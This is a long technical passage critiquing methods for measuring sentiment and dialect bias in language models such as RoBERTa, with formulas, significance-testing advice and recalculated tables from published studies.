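Even after correcting for the prior probability, a change that affects all neutral words together can skew the scores. After a glowing review, a model might assign 90% of the probability in the blank to words of praise such as "great" and "amazing", leaving 10% for neutral words. After a complaint, it might assign 70% to words of criticism, leaving 30% for neutral words, perhaps because complaints end in more varied ways.

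If each neutral word keeps the same share of the remaining probability, each becomes three times as probable after negative reviews. A word with one ten-thousandth of the neutral total goes from 10 to 30 per million. If its standard deviation after positive reviews is 10 per million, it counts as negative even at m = 1.5, and so does every other neutral word that varies to the same degree. This is a common shift in the probabilities of neutral words, and the model has not linked any of them with criticism in particular.

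The softmax formula shows where the shift comes from. The logarithm of a word's probability is its own score z minus the logarithm of a total, Z, that adds up e^z over the whole vocabulary. For one positive and one negative review, the log ratio is therefore

$$\log\frac{p_+(w)}{p_-(w)} = \left(z_w^+ - z_w^-\right) - \left(\log Z_+ - \log Z_-\right)$$

The first bracket depends only on the word's own scores. The second is the same for every word in the vocabulary, and a change in the score of "amazing" alone can change it. Subtracting the log ratio of a control word cancels the second bracket and leaves the difference between the two words' first brackets.

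With many control words, the researcher can subtract their median:

$$r_{\text{adj}}(w) = r(w) - \operatorname*{median}_{c\, \in\, \text{controls}} r(c)$$

The median is safer than the mean because it hardly changes when a few control words really do lean positive or negative. In the next example, the typical control word triples in probability after negative reviews.

| | Per million after positive reviews | Per million after negative reviews | Log ratio | Adjusted log ratio |
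|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical control | 10 | 30 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Word C | 12 | 48 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Word D | 10 | 20 | −0.69 | 0.41 |

Words C and D both look negative before the correction. The correction leaves C slightly negative but makes D positive, because D's probability rises less after criticism than a neutral word's usually does.

Results by Kurita and colleagues look like a common shift of this kind. BERT linked 80.0% of positive character traits more strongly with "he" than with "she", and did the same for 78.9% of negative traits, 88.5% of well-paid job titles and 84.0% of technology skills. Kurita and colleagues conclude that BERT is strongly skewed toward male pronouns. Whatever the cause, the skew hardly depends on whether a trait is good or bad, and dividing by the prior did not remove it. The reworded templates that Seshadri and colleagues tried on RoBERTa also shifted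 good and bad traits in the same direction.

A quick check for the Sentiment Association Test is to add up the probabilities of all the neutral target words after each review and compare the average totals for positive and negative reviews. If the averages are similar, a common shift is unlikely to explain many of the labels. Garg and colleagues do not report these totals.

The correction defines a neutral word as one that moves as the control words do, so it also removes any real lean that the controls share. People expect enthusiasm in a review, so a plain description can be a mild complaint, and a model may have learned this. The researcher should therefore report the median of the control words alongside the adjusted scores. If the controls are the full list of neutral words, about half of the list will lean positive after the correction and half negative, whatever the model does. In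 that case, only the order of the words and the distances between them are meaningful, not the number of positive and negative words.

### Matched guise probing

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method, matched guise probing, which has a more carefully specified score. Its two groups of texts differ in dialect instead of polarity. The method adapts a sociolinguistic technique in which people hear the same content in two accents or dialects and then judge the speakers. Because the content is the same, researchers attribute any difference in the judgements to attitudes towards the dialect.

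Hofmann and colleagues used tweets in African American English and Standardized American English. In one setting, they paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up". In the other, they used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. They put each tweet into prompts that didn't mention race, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', and recorded the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word.

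The score of an adjective x depends on the setting. For n pairs of tweets, with aᵢ in African American English and sᵢ its translation, it is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}$$

For unrelated tweets it is

$$q(x) = \log\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x \mid a_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x \mid s_i)}$$

The formula for pairs averages the logarithms, so every pair counts equally. The formula for unrelated tweets takes the logarithm of a ratio of averages, so a few tweets with high probabilities can dominate the result. In both, a positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) proves that the adjective's prior probability cancels in both formulas.

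As with edited and ordinary reviews, the paired texts give more control and the unrelated ones are closer to real use.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked Americans to pick the traits that best described various ethnic groups. Of the 84 adjectives, 37 were single tokens in every model's vocabulary. RoBERTa linked "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy" most strongly with African American English. Three of these were among the five traits that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933.

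Hofmann and colleagues repeated the measurement with nine prompts. The adjectives' scores from any two prompts correlated above 0.70 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and above 0.50 for GPT-3.5. The scores from paired and unrelated tweets correlated at 0.83 for RoBERTa but only 0.19 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-3.5, "musical" and "artistic" scored high with the paired tweets but not with the unrelated ones.

Unfamiliar spelling and grammar might have produced the same associations. To check, Hofmann and colleagues inserted random errors into the standard tweets, altering each word with a probability of 25%. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average score of the adjectives that people chose in 1933 minus the average score of the other adjectives. The strength was 0.097 for African American English and 0.048 for the garbled tweets, although the garbled tweets were much harder for the models to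 predict. Errors therefore explain at most part of the effect. A similar control would be useful in the Sentiment Association Test if one group of reviews contained more spelling mistakes than the other.

Subtracting the average of the other adjectives also removes any shift that affects all adjectives equally. Such a shift doesn't change the ranking of the adjectives either.

One of the study's employment results is not protected in this way. Hofmann and colleagues scored 84 occupations with prompts such as 'A person who says "…" is a'. The average score was −0.046, so the typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after African American English. The average was negative for all four models where this analysis was possible, from −0.016 for T5 to −0.087 for RoBERTa. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models were less likely to associate speakers of the dialect with any job.

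Occupations may become less probable for reasons that have little to do with employment. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so if occupations lose probability, other words gain it. Those words might be insults or harmless words that suit an informal tweet. Comparing occupations with other nouns, such as "parent" and "neighbour", would help to show whether the shift is specific to jobs. If those nouns became less probable by the same amount, it would not be.

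The reported significance test, t(83) = −7.9, treats the 84 occupations as independent evidence. A shift common to all of them could produce a value like this even if no occupation had its own link to the dialect.

Comparing occupations is more informative. The occupations most strongly linked to African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while the most weakly linked included psychologist, professor and economist. Across the occupations with a prestige rating, stronger links went with lower prestige, and the scores accounted for 19% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the same number to every score cannot create this pattern, because it leaves the slope unchanged. For GPT-3.5 alone, however, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

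The prior probability does matter in the study's simulated trial, where the models had to choose between "convicted" and "acquitted" based only on a tweet by the defendant. This compares two words after one text, so Hofmann and colleagues divided each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without the tweet. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard dialect.

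Later studies using the same scores have not always agreed. When the prompts named race openly, Hofmann and colleagues found mostly favourable associations with African Americans in every model except GPT-2. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also named race openly, but found unfavourable associations in every model it tested. Even with the same formula, the sign of the result may depend on which models and words a researcher chooses.

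### Testing whether a lean could be chance

Garg and colleagues do not report significance tests. With 2,000 reviews on each side this matters little for words that pass their thresholds, but it matters for smaller leans and for studies with fewer reviews. Probabilities in a blank are heavily skewed, so a method that does not assume a normal distribution is best. A permutation test compares the real score with the scores that arise when the labels are assigned at random:

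1. Compute the word's score from the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels "positive" and "negative" among the reviews and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times and count how many of the shuffled scores, k, are at least as far from zero as the real one.
4. Calculate the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1).

The model has already supplied all the probabilities, so this requires no further passes through it.

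How the labels are shuffled should depend on how the researcher collected the reviews. If the reviews are edited pairs, labels should be swapped only within each pair. If they come from several collections, labels should be shuffled only within each collection, so that the positive and negative groups each keep their original mix of film, restaurant and product reviews. This prevents an uneven mix from being mistaken for an effect of polarity.

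*Bias in the Tails* (2026) used a test of this kind to check whether the name on a résumé changed the summaries language models wrote. It swapped the name labels 1,000 times among otherwise matching résumés. Average sentence length differed by less than 0.71 tokens between eight groups defined by race and gender. The differences were statistically significant because the sample was large, but they were too small to matter in practice.

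A larger effect size can be less statistically significant. Kurita and colleagues compared their score with a test based on cosines, using pleasant and unpleasant words and European American and African American targets. The cosine test gave the larger effect size, 1.00 compared with 0.89, but only their own score's effect was significant at the 1% level. They permuted the words, which shows whether a difference between two groups of words is larger than random groupings would produce. Testing a single word such as "cheese" requires shuffling the reviews instead.

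A shift shared by all words also undermines a permutation test. If all neutral words become more probable after negative reviews, the labels do matter for every word, so nearly the whole list will be significant. The solution is to subtract the control words' average log probability from the target's log probability for each review before shuffling. The test then shows whether polarity affects the target differently from the controls.

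### Correcting for 400 words

If none of 400 words leaned either way, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 20 of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each word needs a p-value of at most 0.05/400, or 0.000125. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Hofmann and colleagues used, gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/400, the next with 0.05/399 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

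These levels determine how many shuffles the test needs. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no word could pass, however strong its lean. The test needs at least 7,999 shuffles, and 100,000 would give more stable results. It can use each shuffle for all 400 words.

A researcher who only wants a list of words to examine more closely can accept some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words, for example to 5%, and usually flags more words than Holm–Bonferroni.

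Correcting for multiple tests can change the conclusions. When Husse and Spitz repeated the tests by May and colleagues, some results differed in significance from the originals because Husse and Spitz did not apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For another study they repeated, they could not tell whether the original p-values were two-sided, covering leans in both directions, or one-sided, covering only the expected direction. A two-sided test, like the one above, suits neutral words because there is no reason to expect them to lean in a particular direction.

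### How large a lean has to be

A statistically significant lean can still be too small to matter, so the researcher also needs a minimum size, which the control words can supply. If 95% of the controls have adjusted log ratios between −0.25 and 0.25, a target at −0.10 is within the normal range for a neutral word, even if its p-value is tiny. A target at −0.60 is outside that range, and the ratio of its probability after negative reviews to its probability after positive ones is about 1.8 times that of a typical control.

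Another check is to compare a word's adjusted log ratio with how much that ratio changes between templates, which a mixed model can estimate. If a new template typically changes the ratio by 0.3, a lean of 0.2 from a single template is weak evidence, however many reviews support it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how language models' decisions vary with the way people write, similarly measures the effect of a person's group on the same scale as the effects of rewording a question and reordering the options.

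## Reading the results: the 2022 experiments on RoBERTa

Garg and colleagues scored the same 400 neutral words on four models: RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and a fine-tuned version of each. On every model, far more words scored negative than positive, and fine-tuning more than doubled the number of negative words at the lowest threshold. The appendix table shows both patterns, but several figures in the main text do not match it. The experiments do not establish why more words scored negative.

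### What the fine-tuning did

For fine-tuning, the researchers followed a method from Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. It uses the same template, "It was [MASK].", and trains the model to prefer "great" in the blank after a positive review and "terrible" after a negative one. For a positive review, the training program tries to reduce

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(z_{\text{great}} - z_{\text{terrible}})}\right)$$

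where each z is a word's score before softmax. For a negative review, the two words swap places. No other word's score appears in the formula, so any change in the probability of "cheese" is a side effect. It can still be a large one. The model computes all its scores from one internal representation of the blank, and a change that raises "terrible" also raises words that the model stores in a similar way.

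Garg and colleagues do not report which reviews they used for this training, or how many. They processed two reviews at a time, and one pass through the training set took about 30 minutes, which suggests they used thousands of reviews, compared with the 32 that Gao and colleagues used.

### The first check

To check that RoBERTa-base responds to sentiment, the researchers subtracted the mean probability of the 400 negative words from that of the 400 positive words. The table below gives the results.

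| | After positive reviews | After negative reviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, as printed | 0.0082 | −0.00019 | 0.0084 |
| RoBERTa-base, if 0.0082 should be 0.00082 | 0.00082 | −0.00019 | 0.0010 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-base | 0.0011 | −0.00079 | 0.0019 |

According to the printed figures, fine-tuning shrinks the gap between positive and negative reviews by more than three quarters, yet Garg and colleagues call the result an improvement. One of those figures, 0.0082, is impossibly high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. If it is changed to 0.00082, the gap nearly doubles after fine-tuning, as they describe.

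Multiplying these averages by 400 gives the difference in total probability between the two lists. If the corrected figure is right, RoBERTa-base gave positive words 33 percentage points more probability than negative words after positive reviews, but gave negative words only 8 points more than positive words after negative reviews. Fine-tuning made the two differences more equal, at 44 and 32 points.

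Garg and colleagues also plot the difference for individual reviews and report that "most" have the expected sign, but give no percentage. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) gives percentages for a similar check on three newer models, with 100 prompts in each condition. The models' predictions moved in the right direction for 79% to 95% of the prompts that contained good or bad news. The lowest figure was for good news on a small Llama model.

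### How many words leaned each way

The table below gives the share of the 400 neutral words that Garg and colleagues labelled negative at each threshold, with the positive share in brackets.

| Model | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 17.0% (0.75%) | 3.75% (0.25%) | 0.75% (0%) |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-base | 36.25% (1.75%) | 24.0% (0.25%) | 16.25% (0%) |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% (0.25%) | 2.0% (0.25%) | 0.25% (0%) |
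| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 29.5% (1.25%) | 16.5% (0.25%) | 9.0% (0%) |

The study's headline result is that 157 of the 400 neutral words (39.25%) are biased. This figure means little without a threshold, and the study does not give one for it. In the table, the share of biased words ranges from 0.25% to 38%, depending on the model and on m. A reader could fairly describe RoBERTa-base as biased on about one word in six or on fewer than one in a hundred, depending on m.

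It is also unclear what the 157 words are. They cannot be all the words that leaned positive or negative on at least one of the four models at m = 0.5. The two fine-tuned models have 145 and 118 negative words, so fitting them into 157 would require at least 106 words to be negative on both. At least two thirds of the negative words would then be shared between models, but Garg and colleagues report that 52.7% were shared. The 157 could be the 145 negative words on fine-tuned RoBERTa-base plus the 12 different words that leaned positive on any model, or it could be only the words that both of the study's tests found biased.

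The appendix also lists up to ten "most biased" words for each model and threshold, but these lists are not rankings. On RoBERTa-base, "carrots" is one of only three words that pass m = 1.5, yet it is missing from the ten words listed at m = 0.5. That list begins with "obvious" and "deadly", neither of which passes 1.5.

### Recalculating the reported figures

The main text summarises the table in four numbers that need correction or explanation. The right-hand column contains values recalculated from the table at m = 0.5, not values that Garg and colleagues published.

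| Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|
| The number of negative words is "96.0% higher" than the number of positive words | 381 negative and 16 positive results over the four models, or about 24 times as many |
| Fine-tuning RoBERTa-base raised the number of biased words by 124.6% | 114% (from 71 to 152) |
| Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large raised it by 268% | 141% (from 51 to 123) |
| At least two models share 41.66% of the positive words | 25% (3 of 12) |

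The "96.0% higher" figure is probably the share of all results that were negative, since 381 is 96.0% of 397. Taken literally, it would mean slightly less than twice as many negative results as positive ones, which does not fit the 68 negative words and 3 positive ones on RoBERTa-base.

The 268% is the plain average of two increases. On RoBERTa-large, the number of positive words rose from 1 to 5 (400%) and the number of negative words from 50 to 118 (136%). Four extra positive words therefore raise the average more than 68 extra negative ones. The same method gives 123% for RoBERTa-base, slightly below the reported 124.6%.

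The increases at higher thresholds are much larger than any of these percentages. On RoBERTa-base, fine-tuning raised the number of negative words from 15 to 96 at m = 1 and from 3 to 65 at m = 1.5. Almost as many words passed the highest threshold after fine-tuning as had passed the lowest threshold before it.

The three shared positive words are "shone", "embodiment" and "Indeed". The last two appear only on the fine-tuned models' lists. Garg and colleagues treat the overlap between models as proof of a common sentiment trend, but some overlap would occur by chance. If each model's negative words were picked at random, with the list sizes in the table, about 35% of the words would be on at least two lists. The reported 52.7% is higher, so the models do agree to some extent. But they also share reviews, a template and most of their training, so a flaw in the reviews would produce the same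 agreement.

### Why so many more words leaned negative

The surplus has at least four possible explanations, which can all be partly right: a real lean, a common shift, unequal spreads and a topic confound.

The first check gives some support for a common shift. RoBERTa-base seems to predict criticism after a complaint less strongly than praise after a compliment, which may leave more probability for neutral words. The check cannot confirm this because it gives only the difference between the two lists, not the total for either.

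A rough calculation shows how much a shift could explain. It assumes that probabilities vary equally after both kinds of review, and that the leans of the 400 words, measured in standard deviations, follow a normal distribution. For RoBERTa-base, 17.0% of words are below −0.5 and 0.75% are above 0.5, which implies a mean of −0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the mean were zero instead, about 18 words would be beyond each threshold, rather than 68 below −0.5 and 3 above 0.5. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation is therefore enough to produce the surplus at the lowest threshold. The figure for RoBERTa-large is almost the same. But this distribution would put only one or two words below −1, and 15 were, so the strongest leans probably have some other cause.

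Unequal spreads could have the same effect as a shift, because the decision rule measures negative leans in standard deviations of the positive group. Without any shift, probabilities would have to vary about 2.5 times as much after negative reviews as after positive ones to produce the surplus on RoBERTa-base. A common shift would produce part of this large difference. If every neutral word became twice as probable after negative reviews, its standard deviation there would also double, but the rule would still measure its negative lean in the positive group's smaller standard deviation.

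The words with the strongest leans are not the ones people would call most negative. On RoBERTa-base, only "cheese", "speculation" and "carrots" passed m = 1.5. On RoBERTa-large, the words that passed m = 1 were "cheese", "speculation", "conjecture", "bacterial", "tires", "signals", "ander" and "Minor". The food words and "tires" fit the topic confound described earlier. "Speculation" and "conjecture" are better candidates for a real lean, since both can imply that a claim is unfounded. "Deadly" is on neither list, although it has the most obviously negative meaning. Its absence is only weak evidence against real leans, because the word's probability may vary widely between reviews, which would make its lean look small in standard deviations.

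The following checks would separate the explanations. The first two use only probabilities that the researchers already had.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal spreads | Use one pooled standard deviation for both directions | The surplus mostly disappears |
| Common shift | Subtract the median log ratio of matched control words | Similar numbers of words lean each way |
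| Topic confound | Repeat the test with edited pairs of reviews | "Carrots" and "tires" stop leaning negative |
| Real lean | Apply all three corrections together | The word still leans negative |

If a word passes all three, human ratings can show whether people share the association. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) make this comparison for a model's internal representations, testing how closely the pleasantness of words in them matches human judgements. For the topic confound, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) offers a method that needs only the reviews. It uses matched sentences to separate words that carry sentiment from words that merely accompany it. Two people who sorted such words by hand agreed on 96% of them, so the distinction is usually clear to a reader.

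The direction of a surplus can also depend on the kind of text. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had five chat models, including GPT-4 Turbo, classify texts that people had labelled neutral. On the GoEmotions collection, all five models misclassified neutral texts as negative more often than as positive. The most extreme was a DeepSeek model, with 80.6% against 10.6%. On a collection of tweets, three of the models misclassified neutral texts mainly as positive, and the other two made both errors about equally often. Chen and colleagues suspect that differences in vocabulary between the collections explain this. A negative surplus with one set of reviews is therefore poor evidence that a model links neutral words more strongly to negative sentiment in general.

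### Does fine-tuning strengthen a lean?

Garg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen existing biases, because more words passed each threshold afterwards. The count alone does not show this, since it also depends on how much the probabilities vary. Suppose a word averages 20 per million after positive reviews, with a standard deviation of 15, and 26 per million after negative ones. At m = 0.5, the negative average must exceed 27.5 for the word to count as negative, so it gets no label. If fine-tuning reduces the standard deviation to 10, the cutoff drops to 25 and the word counts as negative, although neither average has changed. Comparing log ratios before and after fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

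Other experiments do show that fine-tuning can give a neutral word a polarity within a given template. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to fill the blank with "cat" after positive sentences and "dog" after negative ones. With 32 training examples, the model classified 91.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 92.7% when the words were "great" and "terrible". When "cat" and "dog" were swapped, accuracy was 86.2%. This might mean that RoBERTa-large already linked "cat" more strongly than "dog" to positive sentences, but results for the swapped version varied widely between training samples.

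In that trial, the researchers chose the neutral words as labels. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, showed that words in the reviews can also become associated with positive or negative sentiment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on Amazon reviews after removing every positive review that contained "movie". Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representations included "film", "music" and "picture"; afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing".

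Chew and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before and after training, and had a separate classifier rate how positive each neighbour was. For "movie", the ratings changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points. When they trained the model on a random sample of reviews of the same size, the ratings changed by 0.09 points. The ratings for "film", which they had not manipulated, changed by only 0.03 points in both cases. When 80% or 90% of the selected reviews had the same sentiment, the effect was similar but weaker.

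The effect also occurs without deliberate selection. In SST-2, 92% of the sentences that mention "Spielberg" are positive. Before fine-tuning, the name's neighbours were mostly similar-looking names, such as "Spiegel" and "Rosenberg". Afterwards, they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". These experiments used a different kind of fine-tuning from the 2022 study, and they measured distances between representations instead of probabilities in a blank. Even so, they suggest an explanation for the 2022 results. If the training reviews mentioned cheese mostly in complaints, fine-tuning would have made "cheese" more negative.

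Studies of other models also suggest that the training data are a source of bias. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) reports that sentiment classifiers depend more on misleading links between a subject and a label when the fine-tuning data are more one-sided. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that slight changes in how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data significantly affected a classifier's bias, whereas changing the model before fine-tuning had little effect. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) reports that some Bengali sentiment datasets produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality whichever model the researchers started from.

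Training that does not teach sentiment labels seems to change word associations less. The main example is instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the probabilities of achievement words and relationship words after positively and negatively framed prompts, much as the Sentiment Association Test does with reviews. After positive prompts, a Llama model ranked the achievement words higher and a Gemma model ranked the relationship words higher. After negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The models differed in the same way before instruction tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found that instruction tuning did not substantially change gender biases. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that a model without instruction tuning already rated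 gains more intensely than losses, as most chat models did.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the 2022 study makes. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels can make a model treat a neutral word as positive or negative, mainly when the training texts link the word with one label, but fine-tuning in general does not strengthen every lean. The 2022 models had to choose between "great" and "terrible", so their training never rewarded treating a text as neutral. Including neutral examples may help. Chen and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned by other researchers on positive, negative and neutral tweets. It misclassified 27% of neutral texts from the collection it was trained on, compared with 63% to 90% for the chat models, but it misclassified 57% of those from GoEmotions, so any benefit was largely limited to familiar kinds of text.

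### Repeating the experiment

Garg and colleagues released their study in April 2022, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test. Scoring the words again on all four models would take only 16,000 passes. Repeating the study exactly would be harder, because the researchers did not identify the reviews or the fine-tuning data and listed only some of the 400 neutral words.

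A new study could answer most of the open questions by publishing, for each model, the mean and standard deviation of every word's probability after positive reviews and after negative ones. Readers could then apply any threshold, pool the standard deviations or look for a common shift without running a model. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the researchers should also train a copy of each model on the same reviews with the labels shuffled. If neutral words lean negative in that copy too, the sentiment labels are not the cause.

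## Checking the score against other tests of the same words

If a model really associates "cheese" with negative sentiment, other kinds of test should show this too. Garg and colleagues proposed a second test, the Sentiment Shift Test, and reported that its results largely agree with those of the Sentiment Association Test. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the second test labels most neutral words as biased.

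### The Sentiment Shift Test

The Sentiment Association Test measures how a review changes the probability of a word. The Sentiment Shift Test works in the opposite direction and measures how a word changes the model's verdict on a review:

1. Add "It was [MASK]." to each review and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The more probable word is the model's verdict. Calculate the model's accuracy on the positive reviews and on the negative ones.
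2. Append the target word to each review K times, before the template. Garg and colleagues used 5, 10 and 15 repetitions.
3. Collect the verdicts again and calculate how much the accuracy has changed in each group.

A word leans negative if it lowers the model's accuracy on positive reviews, and positive if it lowers the accuracy on negative reviews. For example, "deadly" leans negative if five copies of it make the model call some positive reviews terrible.

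Garg and colleagues also calculate the strength of each lean:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{K} \frac{D_{\text{neg}} - D_{\text{pos}}}{K^2}$$

Each D is the accuracy on negative or positive reviews before adding the word minus the accuracy afterwards. Dividing by K² gives more weight to words that change verdicts after few repetitions. With these three values of K, the result for five repetitions gets 73% of the total weight. Garg and colleagues do not define n, but it is presumably 3, the number of values of K.

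In the invented example below, the model starts with an accuracy of 85% on positive reviews and 80% on negative ones.

| K | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews | D_neg − D_pos | Divided by K² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | −4 − 10 = −14 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 65% | 88% | −8 − 20 = −28 | −0.28 |
| 15 | 60% | 90% | −10 − 25 = −35 | −0.16 |

The last column adds up to −1.00, and dividing by 3 gives a strength of −0.33.

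This word changes the verdict on many reviews, yet its score is tiny compared with the published ones. Garg and colleagues report −36.74 for "deadly" in a list that seems to belong to RoBERTa-base before fine-tuning. If accuracy is in percentage points, D_neg − D_pos can never go beyond 200 in either direction, so the largest possible score is

$$200 \times \left(\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{225}\right) \approx 10.9$$

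and dividing by 3 lowers it to 3.6. The published scores must therefore use another unit, possibly the number of reviews. In that case, and without the division by 3, −36.74 would mean that "deadly" moved a net 675 or so of the 4,000 verdicts from "great" to "terrible", assuming the same effect at each K. With the division, it would mean about 2,000. The choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking of the words, but readers cannot tell how many verdicts a given score represents.

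### Most neutral words fail the test

The table below compares the two tests on the same 400 neutral words. It uses the lowest threshold for the Sentiment Association Test and five repetitions for the Sentiment Shift Test.

| Model | Sentiment Association Test | Sentiment Shift Test |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 17.0% negative, 0.75% positive | 31% negative, 57% positive |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-base | 36.25% negative, 1.75% positive | 17.6% negative, 44.5% positive |
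| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% negative, 0.25% positive | 23.17% negative, 63.2% positive |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 29.5% negative, 1.25% positive | 44.8% negative, 44.5% positive |

The Sentiment Shift Test labels 88% of the neutral words as biased on RoBERTa-base, probably because it has no threshold. A word may count as biased after changing the model's classification of only a few of the 4,000 reviews. Almost any added text could change the classification of a review when the model gives "great" and "terrible" about equal probability.

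Nearly all the biased words lean negative in the Sentiment Association Test, but most lean positive in the Sentiment Shift Test on three of the four models. Repeating any word five times might make "great" slightly more probable, which could explain the positive surplus. Both surpluses may therefore come from the procedures rather than the words.

Fine-tuning also affects the results of the two tests differently. In the Sentiment Association Test, it more than doubled the number of biased words on both models. In the Sentiment Shift Test, the share of biased words fell from 88% to 62% on RoBERTa-base and rose only from 86% to 89% on RoBERTa-large. On RoBERTa-base, the score of "deadly" also moved closer to zero, from −36.74 to −24.48, although the score of "shone" rose from 15.52 to 20.62. The second test therefore gives little support to the conclusion that fine-tuning strengthens existing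 biases.

Three changes would make the Sentiment Shift Test more informative. First, a researcher can measure how much the word changes the log ratio of the probabilities of "great" and "terrible", instead of counting changed verdicts. This uses every review, not just those where the two probabilities are close. Second, subtracting the median change for control words removes the effect of adding repeated text. Third, the researcher should set a minimum size for a lean, as in the Sentiment Association Test.

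### How much agreement to expect by chance

Garg and colleagues report that the two tests share 70% of the negative words and 100% of the positive ones. These percentages combine results from all four models, so a word counts as shared even if one test flagged it only on RoBERTa-base and the other only on RoBERTa-large.

The Sentiment Association Test found just 12 different positive words. The Sentiment Shift Test labelled between 44.5% and 63.2% of all neutral words positive on each model, so a word had four good chances of getting onto one of its lists. If the lists were independent, the probability of a random word missing all four would be

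$$0.43 \times 0.555 \times 0.368 \times 0.555 \approx 0.049$$

About 95% of neutral words would then be on at least one list. Of any 12 words picked at random, 11 or 12 would usually be shared, and the probability that all 12 would be is

$$0.951^{12} \approx 0.55$$

A perfect match is therefore more likely than not, even if the tests are unrelated. Independence seems a reasonable assumption here, because Garg and colleagues report that at least two models share 70.6% of the positive words in the Sentiment Shift Test, and independent lists of these sizes would share about 76%. But that figure is also consistent with the lists covering as few as 70% of the neutral words, in which case the probability of a perfect match would be only 1.5%.

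For the negative words, the same calculation gives an expected overlap of 76%, and the reported overlap is 70%. The models' negative lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the correct expected overlap is lower, between 48% and 74%. The reported 70% falls within that range, so the agreement could be entirely due to chance.

A comparison within one model gives better evidence of agreement. On fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, Garg and colleagues ranked the negative words from the Sentiment Shift Test by strength, then checked how the Sentiment Association Test labelled the top 50 and the bottom 50. It labelled 38 of the top group and 28 of the bottom group negative. Since it labelled 36% of all neutral words negative on this model, chance would produce about 18 matches in each group. The tests clearly agree about many negative words on this model.

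Garg and colleagues also take the higher figure for the top group as proof that the strength formula works. This evidence is borderline, because the groups differ by only ten words. The groups may also overlap. With five repetitions, the test found only about 70 negative words on this model, so a top 50 and a bottom 50 would share about 30 words.

Some words get opposite results in different tests. On fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, "familiar" leans negative in the Sentiment Association Test but tops the list of positive words in the Sentiment Shift Test at all three values of K. Both results could be right. People often call a film "familiar" to complain that it is predictable, so the word suits the blank after a bad review. In other texts, "familiar" often describes something comfortable, so adding it to a review may make praise more probable. If so, the Sentiment Association Test measures the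 word as a judgment of the film, while the Sentiment Shift Test measures its effect as part of the review.

### Do words lead models to misread neutral texts?

Someone who uses a model to classify texts will care more about the model's mistakes than about either score. Chen and colleagues studied these mistakes in December 2025, using 7,323 neutral tweets and 12,748 neutral Reddit comments from the GoEmotions collection. They hypothesised that models learn to link certain kinds of words with positive or negative sentiment and then misread neutral texts that contain them. For example, GPT-3.5 classified "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative because the speaker was supposedly not looking forward to the working week.

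The table shows the share of neutral texts that each model classified as positive or negative. The baselines are smaller models that other researchers fine-tuned on texts from the same collection.

| Model | Neutral tweets misclassified | Neutral GoEmotions texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 78.7% | 91.3% |
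| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.2% | 86.2% |

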